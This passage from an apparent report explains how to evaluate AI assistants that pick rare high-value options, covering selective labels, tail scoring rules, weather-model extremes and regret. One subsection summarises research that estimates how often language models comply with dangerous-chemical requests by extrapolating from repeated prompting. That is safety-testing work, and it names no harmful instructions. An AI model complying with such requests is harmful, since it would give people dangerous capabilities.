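The remaining records can also make the wrong system look better. In the running example, Assistant A's funder sees 90% of its grants succeed, but all ten hits are among the rejected proposals, whose value nobody will ever learn. Assistant B's funder sees half of its grants fail. A has the higher success rate, although B captures far more value. A funder who had used both could see the difference in total value, but one who had only ever used A would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

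More data of the same kind does not help, because a funder can collect outcomes for accepted proposals for 20 years and still not know how the rejected ones would have turned out. The missing outcomes can also make the next version of a system worse. The "la Caixa" Foundation retrains its models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to use previously rejected proposals as examples of weak ones, even though no peer reviewer scored them. If the system rejects a good but unusual proposal, the next version may learn to reject others like it. The foundation relies on its experts to keep such cases out of the training data, but the same experts will already have let the rejection through.

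Selective labels also affect the Stanford test. Generalist reviewers at Stanford Impact Labs cut each year's applications to a shortlist of about 15, and only shortlisted proposals could win funding. If the AI gave a high rank to a proposal that the generalists had wrongly rejected, the backtest counted this as the AI's error. This favoured the generalists, which makes it more impressive that the AI matched them. For the same reason, the test could not show that the AI was better at finding hits that people overlook, which would be one of the best reasons to use it.

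Rejections can even perpetuate the lack of data that seems to justify them. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. A rival proposes a similar study of an English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably find the English study more feasible. But if panels always decide this way, the smaller language will never have the data needed to make a proposal about it look feasible.

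### How well human panels spot hits

The discussion so far has used reviewers' judgments as the standard. Evidence on whether those judgments predict results comes mainly from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Selective labels limit this evidence too, because only funded projects have results to measure.

In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications, after controlling for the applicant's track record and other factors. Reviewers therefore seem to know something about which projects will do well, including which will produce influential papers.

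Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because success rates had fallen so far that the choice was usually among applications of that quality. Within this group, the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive projects from less productive ones.

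The two findings are compatible. A correlation shrinks when a study includes only a narrow range of scores. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.5 between scores and results across all applications would fall to 0.26 among the top-scoring fifth. Reviewers can therefore be fairly good at removing weak applications and much worse at choosing among strong ones. Once the weak applications are gone, choosing among the strong ones matters more to a funder looking for hits.

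The "la Caixa" Foundation's own process shows how unstable the ranking of strong applications can be. In 2020, its proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote reviews and the interviews, while shuffling 12 proposals at random would move them an average of 3.97 places. The foundation takes the change as a sign of how important the interviews are, and they may add information that the written reviews lack. But the change would be about as large if either stage, or both, ranked the shortlisted proposals mostly by chance.

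The selective labels problem is less severe for scientific journals, because a paper that one journal rejects can appear in another and collect citations there. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Editors and reviewers did well on average, since the papers they rated higher generally received more citations. Yet the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

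This is a striking example of good average performance alongside failure on the hits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because leading journals reject nearly everything. A journal that accepted 6% of manuscripts at random would have a 42% chance of rejecting all 14 of these papers. The result therefore suggests that editors were not much better than chance at recognising them, but it doesn't show that editors are biased against exceptional papers. Most of the errors happened in the quick first sorting, the stage that funders now want to hand to AI.

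If reviewers are an imperfect guide to value, an AI's agreement with them says surprisingly little about its own ability to find valuable projects. Let a be the correlation between the AI's scores and the reviewers' average, and b the correlation between the reviewers' average and true value. The AI's correlation with true value can then lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = 0.26 and b = 0.5, the AI's correlation with value can lie anywhere from −0.71 to 0.97. Values near the ends are implausible, but ordinary assumptions lead to very different results. If the AI and the reviewers agree only because both partly recognise value, the AI's correlation with value is a/b = 0.52, slightly better than the reviewers'. If they agree only because both like fluent writing, it could be zero. Even if agreement rose to a = 0.6, the range would still run from −0.39 to 0.99.

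Some funders now draw lots among the strongest proposals instead of ranking them, according to Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026). Because chance decides which eligible proposals are funded, the winners' later results are representative of the whole eligible group. A funder that had recorded both AI and reviewer scores before the draw could compare each with those results, but it would learn nothing about the proposals that never reached the lottery.

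## Testing performance on rare, extreme outcomes

Selective labels hide how rejected candidates would have turned out. But even an organisation that knows the outcome of every candidate may have too few hits to test an assistant on.

### How many hits a test needs

If 1% of candidates are hits, a random sample of 100 contains no hits 37% of the time. A test on such a sample can't distinguish an assistant that rejects every hit from one that finds them all. A sample needs about 300 candidates to have a 95% chance of containing at least one hit.

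An assistant can find every hit in a larger sample and still have a substantial miss rate. Suppose a test includes 30 hits, which takes about 3,000 candidates, and the assistant finds them all. An assistant that misses 9.5% of hits would have a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.905^30 is about 0.05, so the test can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% takes 299 hits without a single miss, or about 30,000 candidates. Comparing two assistants also takes a large sample. A tester who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing an assistant that finds 90% of hits from one that finds 80% needs about 200 hits for each, if the two work through separate samples.

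These figures count all hits equally. In the running example, an assistant that finds nine of the ten hits could have missed the one worth 100, which is more than half of their combined value. A tester could measure the average value of the assistant's picks instead, but this takes even more data. When value follows a power law with tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average over n items shrinks in proportion to

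n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

With α = 1.2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 (2^6) times as much data instead of the usual four. At this exponent, the top 0.1% of items hold 32% of the total value, and a test of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of including none of them.

Small samples also make the measured hit rate imprecise. If 20% of a docking program's picks bind, a laboratory that tests 34 of them (the number tested from the smaller cannabinoid library) will find between 3 and 11 actives 95% of the time, a hit rate of 9% to 32%. With 1,500 tests, the range narrows to between 18% and 22%.

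A tester can measure the miss rate with fewer candidates by mixing known past hits with ordinary candidates. A mixture of 300 hits and 300 others contains as many hits as 30,000 random candidates would. The tester then has to adjust the hit rate for the real share of hits, as with the tests on startup founders. Known hits are also a biased sample because somebody had to recognise them. A language model may also remember the famous ones from its training data.

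### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to predict failures such as a language model giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses a prompt once might comply on one attempt in 10,000. The probability that it complies, p, measures how close the prompt is to causing a failure.

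Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then assume that, among the highest scores,

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a line. It shows that the tails of many distributions approach a few standard shapes, one of which gives a straight line here.

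If the line holds, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Extending the line gives a p of about 0.006 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 0.02 for the riskiest of 100,000.

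Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same predictions, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

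A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, did worse. In predicting how often prompts would exceed a given level of risk, the line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the normal distribution by 3.3 to 4.0. The shape of the normal distribution depended mainly on typical prompts, which were poor predictors of the worst ones.

The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the line must also stay straight far beyond the test data, and that it doesn't if the scores have a normal, lognormal or power-law tail. And the test must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment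 of ten billion will contain about 100. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested.

Their solution is to train the model until its worst scores fall close to the line, instead of changing the forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. This is promising for developers, but an organisation that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it this way.

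*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more direct calculation. If a share F of prompts has a risk at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. The paper estimated F from 30% of its prompts and applied the result to the other 70%, a much smaller extrapolation than from 1,000 prompts to 90,000. If no test prompt exceeds the level, the estimate of F is 1 and the formula gives a risk of zero, so it can't replace the line for failures that didn't appear in the test.

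A funder could apply the idea by running an assistant many times on each known hit and recording how often it rejects each one. An assistant that accepted all 30 hits the first time might reject a few of them on one run in ten. But repeated runs only reveal inconsistent judgments. If the assistant always rejects a type of proposal that the test doesn't include, there will be no near misses to extrapolate from.

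### The forecaster's dilemma

Extreme cases matter most, but judging forecasts on those cases alone rewards whoever always predicts disaster, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains.

Suppose disasters happen on ten days out of 1,000. A careful forecaster gives a 16% chance of disaster on 50 risky days, which include eight of the disasters, and a 0.2% chance on the other 950 days, which include two. Another forecaster says 1% every day, and an alarmist says 100% every day. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

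| Forecaster | On the ten disasters | On all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.76 | 0.0087 |
| Always 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| Always 100% | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Someone who looked only at the disasters would choose the alarmist, whose forecasts contain no information.

Point forecasts have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated an outcome with a standard deviation of 1, one third of whose variance was predictable. A perfect forecaster forecast the predictable part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the smaller error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Extreme outcomes are partly luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't predict. When the outcome is 3, the perfect forecast is only 1 on average.

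Public judgments often make this mistake. Lerch and colleagues cite economists who gained a reputation for foresight by predicting the financial crisis of 2007–08, and Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

A test made up only of known hits has the same flaw, because an assistant that approves everything would get a perfect score. Grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. For example, a funder can check what share of the proposals that an assistant gave a 20% chance of success actually succeeded.

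### Scoring the tail while keeping every case

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. It is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than the true distribution. In symbols, if the outcome Y follows the distribution G, then for every forecast F,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)].

The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q², which is lowest at q = 0.1. Absolute error is not proper. Its expected value for the same event is 0.1 + 0.8q, which is lowest at q = 0, so a forecaster does best by forecasting 0% for every event with less than a 50% chance. Averaging the Brier score only over disasters that occurred is also improper, because the best forecast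 is then always 100%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of a quantity. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. For an outcome y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the Brier score for the event "at most z", added up over every possible z. The threshold-weighted CRPS includes only values of z above a threshold u:

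twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ from u to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This tail-weighted score emphasizes extreme outcomes but still uses every case. It equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after raising every forecast value and outcome below the threshold u to u. The threshold must not depend on the outcomes being scored.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, illustrate the score with a local temperature record of 40 °C and a normal forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Adding an alarmist whose forecast has a mean of 45 °C gives these penalties:

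| Mean of the forecast | If the temperature reaches 43 °C | If it reaches only 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 41 °C | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 45 °C | 1.45 | 4.44 |

The two forecasters score equally well on the record day, but the false alarm makes the alarmist's score much worse. In grant review, u could be the value above which a project counts as a hit, provided the assistant gives a range of possible values for each proposal.

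### Wrong tails that average scores cannot detect

Even when weighted, proper scoring rules cannot distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, a result by Brehmer and Strokorb that Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) cite in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. A forecast can have a completely wrong tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

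For example, suppose outcomes come from a standard normal distribution 99.9% of the time and from a power law, with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the other 0.1%. An outcome above 10 then occurs about once in 32,000 cases, but a forecaster who always predicts the standard normal distribution treats it as practically impossible. This error barely affects the expected CRPS, because differences in probability are squared. The expected CRPS of a forecast F exceeds that of the true distribution G by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz, which here is only about 0.000001, compared with a best possible score of about 0.57. Using a threshold-weighted score with a threshold of 10 hardly helps, since the forecaster's expected score is still within 0.001% of the best possible.

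This forecaster would do badly under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, which heavily penalises forecasts that treat an outcome as nearly impossible when it then occurs. The opposite mistake would barely affect the score. If outcomes were always normal and a forecaster added the 0.1% power law, the forecaster would lose no more than about 0.001 in expected score.

Allen and colleagues therefore propose checking tail calibration separately. For a high threshold t, they compare forecasts with outcomes in two ways. The occurrence ratio is

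(share of outcomes above t) / (average forecast probability of exceeding t),

which should be close to 1. The severity check takes each outcome y above t and calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

its position within the part of the forecast that lies above t. These positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose an assistant's forecasts for 1,000 projects imply that 12 will be worth more than 100 units. If 12 are, the occurrence ratio is 1. If the forecasts are also right about how large these values are, about three of the 12 should fall in the top quarter of the forecast distribution above 100. If ten do, the assistant correctly predicted how many projects would exceed 100 but underestimated their value.

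The occurrence and severity checks are both necessary. A forecaster who predicts ten times too many extreme outcomes could still be right about the size of those that occur. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster who predicts the right number of extreme outcomes overall but cannot tell which cases are risky. This forecaster passes the occurrence check but fails the severity check.

Measuring tail calibration requires extreme outcomes, so small samples are still a problem. Twelve observed hits are consistent with a true rate of 6 to 21, which puts the occurrence ratio between about 0.5 and 1.75. An assistant can also be calibrated without being skilled. If it gave every project the same distribution of values, and that distribution was correct overall, it would pass both checks without helping anyone choose between projects. Tail calibration therefore supplements proper scores, which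 reward telling projects apart.

### Weather models and record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting has enough data to apply these ideas. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these models with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF. Across all land forecasts for 2020, most of the AI models had a lower average error than HRES for temperature, and all of them did for wind. But HRES was better at almost every forecast range on the cases that broke local records, including 162,751 heat records. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a heat record exceeded the previous one, the more they underestimated it.

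This looks like a clear case of good average performance hiding failure in the tail, but selecting cases by outcome raises the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on cases where the forecast rather than the outcome exceeded the record, and HRES still outperformed the others.

Critics reply that the models were making different kinds of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 45 °C and a 90% chance of 35 °C, the best forecast by squared error is 36 °C, which doesn't show that a record is possible. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 45 °C. An assistant that gives a single expected value for each research proposal would hide the extremes in the same way.

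But this doesn't fully explain the result. If HRES were a random draw from the same possible outcomes, it would do worse than the average forecast even on record days. In the example, the average forecast misses a 45 °C day by 9 °C. A random draw is right one time in ten and otherwise misses by 10 °C, which gives a root mean squared error of 9.5 °C. HRES must therefore have had better information, a tendency towards extremes, or an advantage in the way it was scored.

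Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and found that, for heat and cold records, the ranking depended on which dataset was treated as the true weather. All three AI models beat HRES when ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which they had trained, supplied both the records and the correct values. HRES did better when the correct values came from its own starting conditions. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so the AI models' weakness there is harder to dismiss as an effect of the dataset chosen.

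More recent AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts covering the range of possible weather, which allows a fairer comparison with ECMWF's physical ensemble. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for heat in 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for record heat 24% better than the physical ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 was also better calibrated in the tail, since records happened 0.97 times as often as it predicted and 1.48 times as often as the physical ensemble predicted.

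Those results used ECMWF's starting conditions as the truth. With ERA5 instead, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some hours. The two datasets differ on which records occurred. ERA5 contains 622,799 and the starting conditions 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 was better by 10% to 19%. This is good evidence that WeatherNext 2 forecasts record heat better than the physical ensemble did, though the evidence covers only one year.

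*Beyond the record*, which used ERA5 as the truth, also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold, with mixed results on wind. In two-day forecasts of record heat, the four AI systems' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble's. For heat far beyond the old records, they were 55% to 62% better, but only 28 cases reached that level. The physical ensemble had predicted such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred, so much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

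Van Velthoven and colleagues show this by splitting each score into the part from records and the part from all other cases. For WeatherNext 2 at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of the improvement came from cases where no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but the part from records is more relevant to someone who wants a system that misses fewer heat records, and it barely changed. For cold far beyond the old records, however, WeatherNext 2 halved the average penalty on the extremes that occurred.

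Even the older models' single-number forecasts may have contained more information about extremes than they appeared to. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used past relationships between forecasts and outcomes to convert the forecasts of HRES and the three AI models into probabilities. After this conversion, two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record thresholds. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, this method fits the conversion to the same data it evaluates, so it measures what a forecaster could ideally extract from the models.

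Together, the newer studies undermine the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond past records. But they don't show that a good average score guarantees accurate forecasts of extremes, since the lightweight AI system GenCast-mini beat the physical ensemble on temperature records and lost to it on wind records.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments cover events closer to research decisions, such as whether a company will reach a goal by a certain date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

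These results are strong evidence that bots have nearly caught up on the average question, but they don't measure performance on rare events separately. The professionals answered 99 questions in the spring round, according to Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the comparison. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

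Suppose 20 of 99 such questions concerned events with a 5% chance, and a bot gave each of them only 1%. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 would happen. The bot would then score better than a forecaster who had correctly said 5%, under any proper scoring rule in common use. If one event did happen, the bot would score worse under the logarithmic rule, but only because of that single question.

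Metaculus could learn more by pooling low-probability questions across many rounds and checking how often the events happened. It would have to select them by a forecast made in advance, such as the professionals' median, because selecting questions where something surprising happened would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. With 1,000 questions at a true 5%, about 50 events would happen, enough to show that a bot forecasting 1% each time was too low. If the true chance were 0.1%, only about one of the 1,000 events would happen.

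## Regret: measuring the decision rather than the prediction

Regret measures the expected value lost by acting on a wrong forecast, so a forecast error matters only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of success, but a bot forecasts 1%. If success would pay $10 million, the project isn't worth funding at either probability, so the error causes no regret. If success would pay $30 million, the project has an expected profit of $0.5 million, which a funder who believed the forecast would give up.

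### One choice or a budget of choices

For a single choice among options with values v₁, v₂, ..., vₙ, the regret of choosing option j is

regret = (highest of all the values) − vⱼ.

For a budget of k choices,

regret = (sum of the k highest values) − (sum of the k chosen values).

In the running example, the best 100 proposals are worth 280 units. Assistant A's choices are worth 90, so its regret is 190. Assistant B's are worth 230, so its regret is 50. Because regret is measured in units of value, a funder can compare it with the price of reducing it. If a unit is worth $10,000, switching from A to B is worth $1.4 million.

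The size of regret depends on the pool, which makes it hard to compare across pools. Recovery puts it on a common scale:

recovery = (value chosen − value of random choice) / (best possible value − value of random choice).

Funding 100 proposals at random would yield 28 units on average. A's recovery is therefore (90 − 28) / (280 − 28), or 25%, and B's is 80%. The study of AI judges choosing among four answers used the same measure. Recovery is lower than value captured because it gives no credit for what random picks would have found. This matters most when the budget is large. If the funder could afford 500 of the 1,000 proposals, an assistant that captured 60% of the value would have a recovery of only 20%, since random funding would capture half.

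### Learning which option is best

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. Let μᵢ be the average payoff of option i and μ* the highest average. If the person chooses option Iₜ in round t and recommends option J after n rounds, then

cumulative regret = Σ (μ* − μ_Iₜ), summed over the n rounds

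simple regret = μ* − μ_J.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) explains when to use cumulative regret and when to use simple regret. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream should use simple regret, because it cares only about the formula it finally sells.

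The two measures can favour different plans. Suppose A's picks are worth 0.9 units on average and B's 2.3, but a funder doesn't know this and makes 100 trial grants to find out. Each assistant has its own pool like the one in the example, and the funder draws at random from the assistant's picks.

| Plan | Expected cumulative regret | Expected simple regret |
|---|---|---|
| 50 grants from each assistant | 70 | 0.05 |
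| 10 from each, then 80 from the leader | 51 | 0.46 |

Committing early saves money during the trial, but a third of the time none of B's first ten grants is a hit, and the funder settles on A.

Bubeck and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Take yes-or-no payoffs and at least three options. If a method keeps cumulative regret below a constant times ε(n), its expected simple regret is at least

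(Δ/2) × e^(−Dε(n))

for some ordering of the options, where Δ is the gap between the best two and D is a constant. The best methods for cumulative regret hold it to about ln n, so their simple regret can shrink only as a power of n. Sampling all options equally makes it shrink exponentially. This advantage appears in long trials. In short ones, methods designed for low cumulative regret can still give the better recommendation.

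### When only the best find counts

A company that will develop only one compound gains nothing from its second-best find. Carpentier and Valko (2026), in *Extreme bandits*, a paper first presented in 2014, define extreme regret for such searches:

extreme regret = max over k of E[best of n draws from option k] − E[best of the n draws made].

The same idea applies to a single round of funding. Suppose Assistant C funds the proposal worth 100 and 99 worthless ones, while Assistant D funds every valuable proposal except that one. C's choices are worth 100 units in total and D's are worth 180, so D has an ordinary regret of 100 and C has one of 180. But C found the best proposal, which is worth 90 more than the best one D funded. A funder that benefits from every successful project should therefore prefer D, while a company that can use only one should prefer C.

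Carpentier and Valko point out that heavy-tailed sources often have low averages, so methods that seek the highest average do badly at this task. For a power law with minimum m and tail exponent α above 1, the expected best of n draws is approximately

m × n^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Suppose projects in one field have m = 2 and α = 3, for an average value of 3, and those in another have m = 0.5 and α = 1.5, for an average of 1.5. The expected best of 100 projects is about 13 in the first field and 29 in the second. With fewer than nine projects, however, the field with the higher average also has the higher expected best.

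Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates each option's tail and draws from the one with the highest plausible maximum. They prove that its regret becomes negligible relative to the best achievable result as the number of draws grows, provided the tails are close to power laws. A later analysis, *Max K-armed bandit* (2017), likewise proves efficiency only for long runs, so neither guarantee is of much use to a funder that makes a dozen grants a year.

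Recent work uses the idea to search for software. Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, choose which type of machine learning model to spend tuning time on, since only the best tuned model will be used. They found that the type with the highest average performance need not have the highest maximum. But the results were bounded and clustered near the top, the opposite of a heavy tail, so methods built for heavy tails fitted them badly. Their own method tries the option with the highest value of

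(best result so far) + (a × ln t / nᵢ)²,

where nᵢ is the number of times it has tried option i, t is the round and a controls exploration. This did better than earlier methods on four benchmarks. Caring only about the best find therefore doesn't imply that the values have a heavy tail, and it is worth checking their distribution before choosing a method.

*BALLAD* (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026) applies extreme bandits to language models that write problem-solving code. The system favours models that occasionally produce excellent programs over models that are good on average. Across three planning problems, its mean score was 6.13, against 6.24 for a standard bandit method based on averages (lower is better). The standard deviations between runs were 0.17 and 0.36, with three runs each, so this is only weak evidence for the approach.

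The best set of options may also differ from the options that look best individually. If only the best outcome counts, a set S is worth E[max of Xᵢ for i in S], which *On the Sublinear Regret of Continuous K-Max Bandits* (2025) uses as its reward. Suppose a funder can back five projects. Safe ones always yield 3, and risky ones have a 10% chance of yielding 20 and otherwise yield nothing. The expected best outcome is 3 for five safe projects, 8.2 for five risky ones, and 8.8 for four risky ones and one safe one. An assistant that scores each proposal separately can't find this last combination.

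### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. For a loss L and a level q, which is 0.9 for the worst tenth,

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(0, L − η)] / (1 − q) }.

The best η is the threshold where the worst outcomes begin. If one assistant has a regret of 20 every year, and another has a regret of 100 in one year out of ten and zero in the rest, the second has a lower average regret (10 against 20) but a higher CVaR (100 against 20).

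CVaR can be applied to regret or to the outcome itself, and the two can favour different decisions. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, compare a road that always takes 30 minutes with a route that takes 40 minutes nine days in ten but only 5 on the tenth, when a tunnel is open. In the worst tenth of cases, the road takes 30 minutes and the tunnel route 40, so CVaR of travel time favours the road. But the road's regret is 25 minutes when the tunnel is open, and the tunnel route's regret never exceeds 10, so CVaR of regret favours the tunnel route, even though it is slower on nine days out of ten and by 6.5 minutes on average.

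CVaR of regret therefore suits an organisation that mainly fears missing a rare opportunity and will accept worse ordinary results to reduce that risk. An organisation that fears ruin should apply CVaR to its outcomes instead, because missing an opportunity rarely causes bankruptcy.

### Training a model on its decisions

Decision-focused training fits a model to minimize the regret its predictions cause rather than their error. Suppose three routes take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. A model that predicts 12, 11 and 30 has a mean absolute error of 1 minute but picks the second route, so its regret is 2 minutes. Another model that predicts 20, 25 and 60 has a mean absolute error of nearly 18 minutes but picks the fastest route, so its regret is zero.

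Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define the decision loss as

loss(ĉ, c) = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c),

where c lists the true costs, ĉ the predicted ones, and w(·) is the decision that would be best for given costs. This loss is hard to train on, because a small change in the predictions usually leaves the decision unchanged and then suddenly flips it. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with SPO+, a loss that changes continuously and is never lower than the true one.

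In one illustration, a model must choose between two roads whose costs follow curves, but it can only fit a straight line to each. The lines with the smallest squared error follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model makes wrong choices near the crossing. The lines with the smallest decision loss fit the data very poorly, but with them the model picks the cheaper road in all 20 training cases.

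In their simulations, training on SPO+ beat least squares when the true relationship was strongly curved and the model was linear. When the relationship was nearly linear, least squares did about as well, and sometimes slightly better. This makes sense because, when costs add up, a model that correctly predicts every expected cost also leads to the decision with the lowest expected regret. If a model is too simple to do that, it helps to train it to be accurate where its errors would change the decision.

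Low average regret doesn't guarantee low regret in the worst cases. Mandi and colleagues compared three training methods on route-finding and the knapsack problem, which resembles choosing projects within a budget. The table gives the average regret in the worst tenth of 1,000 test cases.

| Task | Trained on squared error | Trained on average regret (SPO+) | Trained on CVaR of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
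| Routes, standard data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Knapsack, standard data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Routes, long-tailed data | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, long-tailed data | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |

On the long-tailed data, training on average regret did about twice as badly as training on ordinary squared error. Mandi and colleagues designed these data so that the options with the best averages would occasionally fail badly, so the results show that the problem can occur but not that it is common. In a grant programme, the rare outcomes that matter are mostly successes, so the two methods could compare differently there.

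### Problems with measuring regret

Regret requires the value of the options not taken, which selective labels hide. If the funder in the running example knew only the values of the proposals it had funded, it would find nothing better than its own choices and calculate a regret of zero for either assistant. Comparing two assistants is easier, because the best possible value cancels out:

regret of A − regret of B = value of B's choices − value of A's choices.

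A funder that backs every proposal either assistant picks can therefore tell which has the lower regret, though not how much value both missed.

Judging a choice against the best outcome in hindsight is also unfair when outcomes depend partly on chance. Among 1,000 equally promising projects whose results vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best will turn out about 3.2 above the average. Every choice therefore has an expected regret of about 3.2, which no assistant could reduce.

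One outlier can dominate regret, so luck can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. B's regret would have tripled if it had missed the proposal worth 100. Someone who picked 100 proposals at random would have a one in ten chance of including that proposal, and would then have a lower regret than A. Among 20 such pickers, there is an 88% chance that at least one beats A. Over five rounds with new pools of the same kind, a random picker's chance of having a lower total regret than A falls to about 1 in 2,000. Accuracy also helps distinguish luck from skill, because random picking is only 82% accurate on average, against A's 98%. Low regret with poor accuracy is therefore a reason to run more rounds before trusting an assistant, although B shows that this combination can also reflect real skill.

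Choosing and scoring on the same data inflates the measured gain, because the choice partly reflects luck in that data. Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, studied route-planning programs that generate many candidate routes for each problem and keep the best. Bae tested how much they would gain from a better division of a fixed number of attempts among problems. When the same samples were used to choose the division and to measure its benefit, the gain appeared to be 2.2% to 2.6%. An exact calculation later put it at 1.1% to 1.6%. Choosing on half the samples and scoring on the other half gave only 0.2% to 0.5%. Bae at first concluded from this that there was no detectable gain, but withdrew that conclusion in November 2026. Separate test data guard against luck, but splitting a small sample can hide a real improvement.

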